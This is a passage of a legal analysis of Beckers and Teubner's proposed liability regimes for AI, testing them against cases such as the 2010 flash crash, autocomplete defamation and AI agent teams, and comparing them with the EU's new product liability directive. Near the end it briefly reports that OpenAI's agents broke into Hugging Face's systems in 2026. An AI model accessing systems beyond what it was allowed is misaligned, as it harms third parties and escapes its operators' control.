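The news organisation recovers €450,000 if the two criteria count equally and €533,333 if control counts double. The producer would owe €100,000 if only benefit counted and €600,000 if only control counted. The percentages would also be open to dispute, because it's unclear whether the newspaper's benefit is the extra subscriptions from one story or the value of its reputation, and whether a producer controls software that a customer has set up in its own way.

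Beckers and Teubner compare their network shares with market-share liability. American courts developed that rule because victims of diethylstilbestrol, a drug sold by many manufacturers, couldn't show who had made the pills that harmed them. Market share is a single number that a court can work out from sales figures, but network share combines two quantities that nobody routinely records. Without a default formula, network members could spend years arguing about how to divide liability. Firms that know they will work together could agree on a formula in advance.

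In the longer term, Beckers and Teubner propose making the hybrid itself a full legal person. The victim could then sue the hybrid directly, but somebody would first have to give it money to pay damages, and a team that exists for one investigation is unlikely to have any. Network liability looks more useful for now because it applies to people who can already pay.

### When algorithms set one another off

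The interconnectivity risk comes from crowds, which are groups of algorithms that nobody put together. Beckers and Teubner describe such a group as "arising from chance encounters". They would spread the victim's loss across the industry concerned, because the victim can't identify one algorithm as the cause.

Ochs reports that in the German edition, those who help create the risk must join a risk pool. A regulatory agency runs the fund, decides on compensation and determines who pays. Members pay in advance according to market share. After a disaster, the agency can require further payments based on their "problem-solving capacity", which seems to mean their ability to repair the damage and prevent a repeat. A firm with a tenth of the market would pay about a tenth of the advance contributions, but might have to pay much more later if it were best able to fix the problem.

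Neither measure rewards a firm for running safer algorithms. A careful firm and a reckless one with equal market shares pay the same in advance, and a firm might even hesitate to build expertise that would raise its bill. García-Micó believes the fund keeps liability law's power to steer behaviour. If so, most of that power must come from what Beckers and Teubner call a "digital clean-up", in which the agency could order firms to make automated operations reversible, install firewalls, slow the connections between systems or shut dangerous systems down.

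Their model is the US Superfund, a programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. They like it because it deals with the wider damage and with prevention. They also describe compensation for individuals as one of its aims, which is misleading, because the Superfund pays for cleaning up sites and people who fall ill from the waste have to sue under ordinary tort law. American authorities also still look for responsible polluters and pursue those they can identify. The Superfund is therefore a good precedent for the clean-up orders but a poor one for the payments to victims.

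### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. American prosecutors later charged the trader Navinder Sarao with spoofing, which means tricking other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Beckers and Teubner accept that spoofing triggered the crash, but argue that most of the damage came from high-frequency trading algorithms with very similar programming, which reinforced one another's moves faster than any human could step in. In their 2010 report, US regulators emphasised a different trigger, a large investor's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts.

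Either way, a human decision came first, yet Beckers and Teubner write in a footnote that any human involvement would move a case to one of the other two regimes. They must mean involvement in the chain reaction itself. Otherwise almost no case would qualify, including their main example, since people always switch the algorithms on.

Under their proposal, producers and users of trading algorithms would pay into a fund through a small market access fee, based on their market share. Financial supervisors would oversee the fund, and injured investors would apply to it for compensation. Investors would get nothing for ordinary price swings. They would have to show that the networked algorithms had breached regulations or other rules of conduct for trading.

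It's hard to see how victims could show a breach if every algorithm worked correctly, as Beckers and Teubner say of this type of case. Sarao's spoofing was certainly illegal. A fund that paid for its consequences would help investors, since no single trader could cover such losses, but in that case someone is responsible. If nobody broke any rule, requiring a breach excludes the victims the fund is meant to help.

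One solution is a rule about the systems' combined effect. For example, a regulator could forbid trading systems from jointly moving a price by more than a set percentage within five minutes when no news explains the change. It could then establish a breach from price records without identifying a culprit. This fits the Yale article, which requires only that a breach "can be attributed to interconnected algorithmic decisions". In practice, though, the fund would be insurance against a defined event, so it would be simpler to define that event without calling it a breach.

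What happened after the crash supports the case for clean-up powers more than the case for compensation. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast. Beckers and Teubner list both reversal and slowing down as remedies, and neither required a fund. Compensation would matter more in fields where no central exchange can undo the damage.

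### Which rule applies?

Under the rules in the Yale article, a court tries principal-agent liability first and then network liability, and the victim can turn to the fund only if both fail. This fixed order seems to conflict with a heading in *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence*, "No Priority for a Liability Regime". The two are compatible if the order is only where a court starts looking and doesn't make one regime more important than another. The order is sensible because a whole industry shouldn't pay for harm that a court can fairly assign to one firm.

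Suppose Google's autocomplete adds the word "fraud" whenever someone types a certain businesswoman's name. If autocomplete is a digital assistant, as Beckers and Teubner class it, Google would presumably pay as the principal. Under García-Micó's classification, she would instead claim from an industry fund. One could also argue that autocomplete is a hybrid, since its suggestions depend partly on what other people have typed. Google could then try to recover a share of the compensation from millions of its users, which would be absurd.

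Courts have often dealt with this problem. Karapapa and Borghi counted more than 25 autocomplete cases in over 10 jurisdictions. More recently, a Munich court considered Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the court treated an overview as Google's own content because the system composes new statements rather than merely listing links. It held Google responsible because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. Principal-agent liability would probably also make Google the defendant, but the court didn't treat the software as anyone's agent.

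ChatGPT is harder to place, and Beckers and Teubner added a case on it to the German edition. In the opening chapter, Beckers and Teubner list text generation among the contractual tasks that people delegate to software, alongside care robots and robo-advice. That suggests an assistant. But they also say that separating human from algorithmic decisions is especially difficult in long exchanges with ChatGPT, which suggests a hybrid. (One of their examples needs neither regime. A lawyer who files a brief citing a judgment that the AI made up has simply failed to check it.)

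The choice can mean that a user with more influence over a text pays less for its mistakes. If a consultant types one instruction and sends the resulting report to a client, she alone is liable for ChatGPT's mistakes. If she spends a week reworking the report with ChatGPT, the two may count as a hybrid, and under the rule in the Yale article the producer, OpenAI, pays first. This also gives her a reason not to keep a record of who wrote what. A court could avoid this by presuming that whoever delivers the text to a client is the principal.

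The boundary between hybrids and crowds is also where Ochs found the theory in tension with itself, since it separates technology from society for crowds but not for hybrids. He mostly excuses this because Beckers and Teubner set out to apply social theory, not to develop it, and the liability framework still seems coherent to him. His judgment is fair when a case clearly belongs on one side of the boundary, as the flash crash does, but it is less reassuring when connected algorithms work inside a single firm.

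Suppose the vegetable wholesaler now runs a team of AI agents. The delivery agent marks a grower's lettuce as "held" because the lorry has broken down. In the firm's records, "held" usually means a quality problem, so the stock agent withdraws the lettuce from sale. The customer agent then tells forty restaurants that the lettuce is under inspection, and the grower loses the restaurants' business. Each agent made a reasonable decision with the information it had, and no employee saw the messages.

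Read literally, the definitions assign this case to the fund. The agents are interconnected, they caused the harm together, and no human took part, so this isn't a hybrid. Other firms in the industry would then pay for harm caused by one company's agents. Worse, the wholesaler could escape principal-agent liability by splitting one agent into five.

The better answer is to treat the team as a single agent and make the wholesaler pay, because the wholesaler chose the agents, gave them a common task and profits from their work. A court could ask whether a competent dispatcher with all the team's information would have sent those messages. Beckers and Teubner might hesitate, because their English book discusses vicarious liability for a "whole interconnected AI-system" under a heading about mismatched solutions. But that chapter is about crowds, and their reasons for giving up on finding a responsible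 actor don't apply to a team that one firm set up. This matters in practice because they expect connections between algorithms to become more common.

The answer changes if the wholesaler's buying agent bids against the agents of forty rivals, and together they drive the price of tomatoes to ten times its normal level. No firm assembled that group or could have stopped it alone. The fund is then the natural source of compensation, provided that someone can identify which rule the bidding broke.

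## How does the model compare with European Union law?

The European Union has not adopted any of Beckers and Teubner's three regimes. It makes producers pay when defective AI systems injure people or damage their belongings. Its new product liability rules would give the victims in the three test cases almost nothing, because those victims lost money or reputation.

### From electronic persons to defective products

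The European Commission proposes EU laws, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have to agree on them. Four attempts to deal with AI liability have had very different outcomes.

| Attempt | Who would pay | Nearest of the three regimes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's resolution, February 2017 | The robot itself, as an electronic person | None | The Commission made no such proposal |
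| Parliament's draft regulation, October 2020 | Operators of high-risk AI, even without a wrongful decision | Principal-agent liability | The Commission chose producer liability instead |
| AI Liability Directive, September 2022 | Anyone whose fault caused the harm | None | The Commission withdrew it in 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive, September 2022 | Producers of defective products | Network liability, where several firms made the product | EU law since 2024; national laws due by 9 December 2026 |

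In its resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament only asked the Commission to consider some options. One was to make the most sophisticated robots electronic persons in the long run, so that they would owe compensation themselves. Beckers and Teubner reject this for today's systems. Another was a compensation fund for damage caused by robots, which is closer to what Beckers and Teubner propose for interconnected algorithms.

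By 20 October 2020, the European Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic personality and wanted operators to pay. Wagner explains that its draft distinguished two kinds of operator. The "frontend" operator controls the system and benefits from using it, like a hospital with a diagnostic program. The "backend" operator is more or less the manufacturer, if it keeps supplying data and services after the sale. Beckers and Teubner would also use control and benefit to divide the cost of a hybrid's mistakes. But the draft would have made operators of high-risk systems pay even if the system had made no wrongful decision, which is their objection to strict liability.

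The Commission's product liability proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) dates to 28 September 2022, instead put the burden on producers. At the same time, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which dealt only with evidence in cases about fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose information about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's carelessness had led to the AI's output.

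The AI Liability Directive would not have closed the responsibility gap, because a claim would still have required that a human had been careless. It would have helped where somebody in a human-machine team made a mistake and the victim couldn't prove how the mistake led to the damage. Wagner doubted at the time that the directive was necessary, since it mostly targeted the same manufacturers as the product liability proposal.

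### What the new directive covers

A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It treats all software as a product, including AI systems that customers use only online, and treats AI providers as manufacturers.

This changes the outcome for the supermarket customer whose foot was under the shelf-stacking robot's crate. The customer can now claim from the robot's manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, but has to show that the robot was less safe than the public may expect. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. It can't avoid liability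 by showing that the fault developed after the sale if the fault lies in software it still controls.

According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers that design products able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The directive therefore closes much of the responsibility gap for physical injuries without treating the robot as an actor.

European Union law also helps some victims of human-machine teams. If a surgeon's mistake and a defect in a surgical robot together injure a patient, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. Beckers and Teubner's one-stop shop would have a similar effect without requiring a defect.

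Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. Beckers and Teubner's rule for digital assistants covers decisions that no programmer could foresee, and a manufacturer could cite this unpredictability in its defence.

That argument shouldn't succeed often. Robot makers know that learning systems sometimes misjudge gaps, even if they can't predict which ones, so a court could say that they should have discovered that a safeguard was missing. The answer may also depend on the country. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft law leaves out the defence, while the German, Dutch and Swedish drafts keep it.

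### The three cases under the directive

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so the three cases have to be imagined with new software. Even then, two limits in the directive stand in the way. Only human beings can claim, not companies. And the European Parliament and Council compensate for only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
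- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody used for professional purposes.

A person who suffers one of these harms can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as wages lost during a hospital stay. But the preamble states that pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself.

In the robo-advice case, Samathur Li suffered only financial loss. He could hardly call it corrupted data, since his account correctly recorded a bad trade. In the real dispute, Li's company lost the money, and it couldn't claim under the directive.

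The problem has become more practical since K1. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, but this makes it liable for injuries, not lost money.

Companies are excluded, including those falsely accused in the adapted Panama Papers case. A falsely accused person has a slightly better claim, because the list includes psychological illness, though not loss of reputation. Someone who became clinically depressed after the story could therefore seek the cost of treatment and the earnings lost through the illness, but not the income lost because customers believed the story.

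That person would still have to show that a product was defective. The directive does not treat information as a product, so the article itself doesn't count. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view of the old rules in 2021, when it held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The claim would have to concern the document-sorting software, which in Beckers and Teubner's version worked as its programmers intended. A design can be defective even if it works as intended, but the claimant would have to show that the software lacked the safety the public may expect, a test poorly suited to a program that sorts documents.

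Investors in the flash crash lost money too, so their claims fail for the same reason as Li's. The directive can help when interconnected products cause physical harm. Suppose a smoke alarm tells a smart lock from another manufacturer to open, the lock treats the signal as a break-in and stays shut, and the resident suffers burns. A court deciding whether the lock was defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. If both products were defective and contributed to the injury, the resident can claim the full amount from either manufacturer, so an industry fund would add little.

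The directive allows for something like a fund. If nobody is liable, or the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a national scheme, preferably without public money. But the scheme is optional and covers only damage from defective products. It would not cover harm from the interaction of algorithms that each worked correctly, which is what Beckers and Teubner's fund is for.

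So the directive's new product rules cover almost none of what the three victims in Beckers and Teubner's main examples lost. The victims may still sue under national contract or tort law.

### Could a member state adopt the three regimes anyway?

Member states may not make their product liability rules stricter or milder than the directive, except where it allows them to. But the directive does not affect contract law or tort claims that rest on something other than a defect. A German court could therefore hold Costa liable as K1's principal without breaching the directive. His liability would rest on K1's wrongful decision, and the directive would not cover the kind of damage involved.

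Denmark is already relying on this freedom for a different purpose. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, the Danish government wants to keep a rule requiring distributors of defective products to prove that they were not at fault. The firm expects disputes over whether EU law permits this.

Network liability could face a similar problem. If someone injured by a hybrid sued the producer, the producer could object that the claim is really product liability without the requirement of a defect. The objection would be much weaker for financial or reputational losses, because the directive leaves compensation for these to other rules.

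### Where the law stands in December 2026

Not all member states will meet the deadline of 9 December. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026. By Reed Smith's count in August, another twelve states had drafts and seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany has since adopted its law. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the Bundestag passed the law that month. At least four of the 27 states have therefore adopted their laws, and probably more, since the Dutch and Slovak bills were also heading for adoption in the autumn. Austria will be late, as its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament when Januschewsky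 (2026) wrote *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December. The delay matters to victims because they normally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their own country has put it into law.

The Commission has not reopened AI liability, but some members of Parliament want it to. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialists and Greens called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive a mistake. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the withdrawal, saying that the Council had been very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. Síkela added that the AI Act (the EU's main law on AI safety) and the new product liability rules already cover some aspects of liability.

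*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has also insisted that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. That may be true of preventing harm, but Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, points out that its fines punish companies without compensating victims.

The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. An incident mentioned in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) shows why. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new directive protects only human beings, so it does not help Hugging Face.

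Principal-agent liability looks like a much better fit. OpenAI set the agents to work, and an employee who broke into another company's systems would clearly have acted wrongfully. Ordinary negligence law could cover the break-in if OpenAI should have foreseen it. Beckers and Teubner's rule would make OpenAI pay even if it had taken every care and couldn't have foreseen what the agents would do.

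Reviving the AI Liability Directive in its old form would not achieve this, because Hugging Face would again have to show fault. Parliament can ask for a new proposal but can't make one itself. The centre-right opposes the idea. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member who led Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, says the EU already has a full rulebook.

### A European fund for the world to copy

Beckers and Teubner's own proposal for the EU concerns interconnected algorithms. These cause harm across borders, so the ideal would be a fund set up by worldwide agreement and run by national authorities. García-Micó reports that Beckers and Teubner offer a European fund as the more realistic option. They hope other countries would adopt it through the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU standards to become global.

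The Brussels effect works best for the design of products. When the EU required phones to have a common charging port, Apple changed the iPhone everywhere instead of making a separate European model. But a trading firm can pay a fee on its European business and nothing elsewhere. For the fund to spread, other governments would have to copy it, and firms would have good reason to lobby against it. The safety changes ordered by the agency might spread more easily, since a firm that has to build an emergency stop for its European systems may as well use it in New York.

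Wagner hopes for a Brussels effect too, but from the product liability reform, which he thinks could become a worldwide benchmark. His hope is more realistic for now because that law exists. National governments couldn't agree on a few rules of evidence for AI cases, so they are unlikely to agree soon on a compulsory levy for whole industries.

### Reception and influence

Other scholars have cited the book and some have praised it, but there is no documented influence on EU legislation.

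García-Micó agrees most clearly with Beckers and Teubner. He concludes that their rules strike a good balance between compensation, innovation and prevention, though he misleadingly labels them "sectorial". His review is only a few pages long and he raises no objections, so he endorses the theory more than he tests it. A two-page *Book review* (2022) in the *Commonwealth Judicial Journal* at least brought the book to judges' attention.

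Wagner's article shows why citing the book shouldn't count as agreeing with it. He cites it when explaining that autonomous systems make their own decisions, but then argues for producer liability.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, instead recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for each. The recommendation is Bertolini's and does not represent Parliament's position. According to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025), he thought the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive would probably leave Europe with a patchwork of national rules, but considered the original proposal worse than no law.

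With a single operator, victims would know whom to sue without first working out whether their case involved an assistant, a hybrid or a crowd. But Bertolini uses the AI Act's definition of high risk, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. The Act's list includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but not investment advice, journalism or share trading as such. His rule would therefore probably not cover any of Beckers and Teubner's three cases, and the new directive doesn't cover them either.

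The directive shares some features with their model, such as joint liability for several companies and room for compensation schemes. These similarities are poor evidence of influence because both ideas are older than the book. The 1985 directive already made producers jointly liable, and Parliament listed a compensation fund as an option in 2017, a year before Teubner published the first version of the theory.
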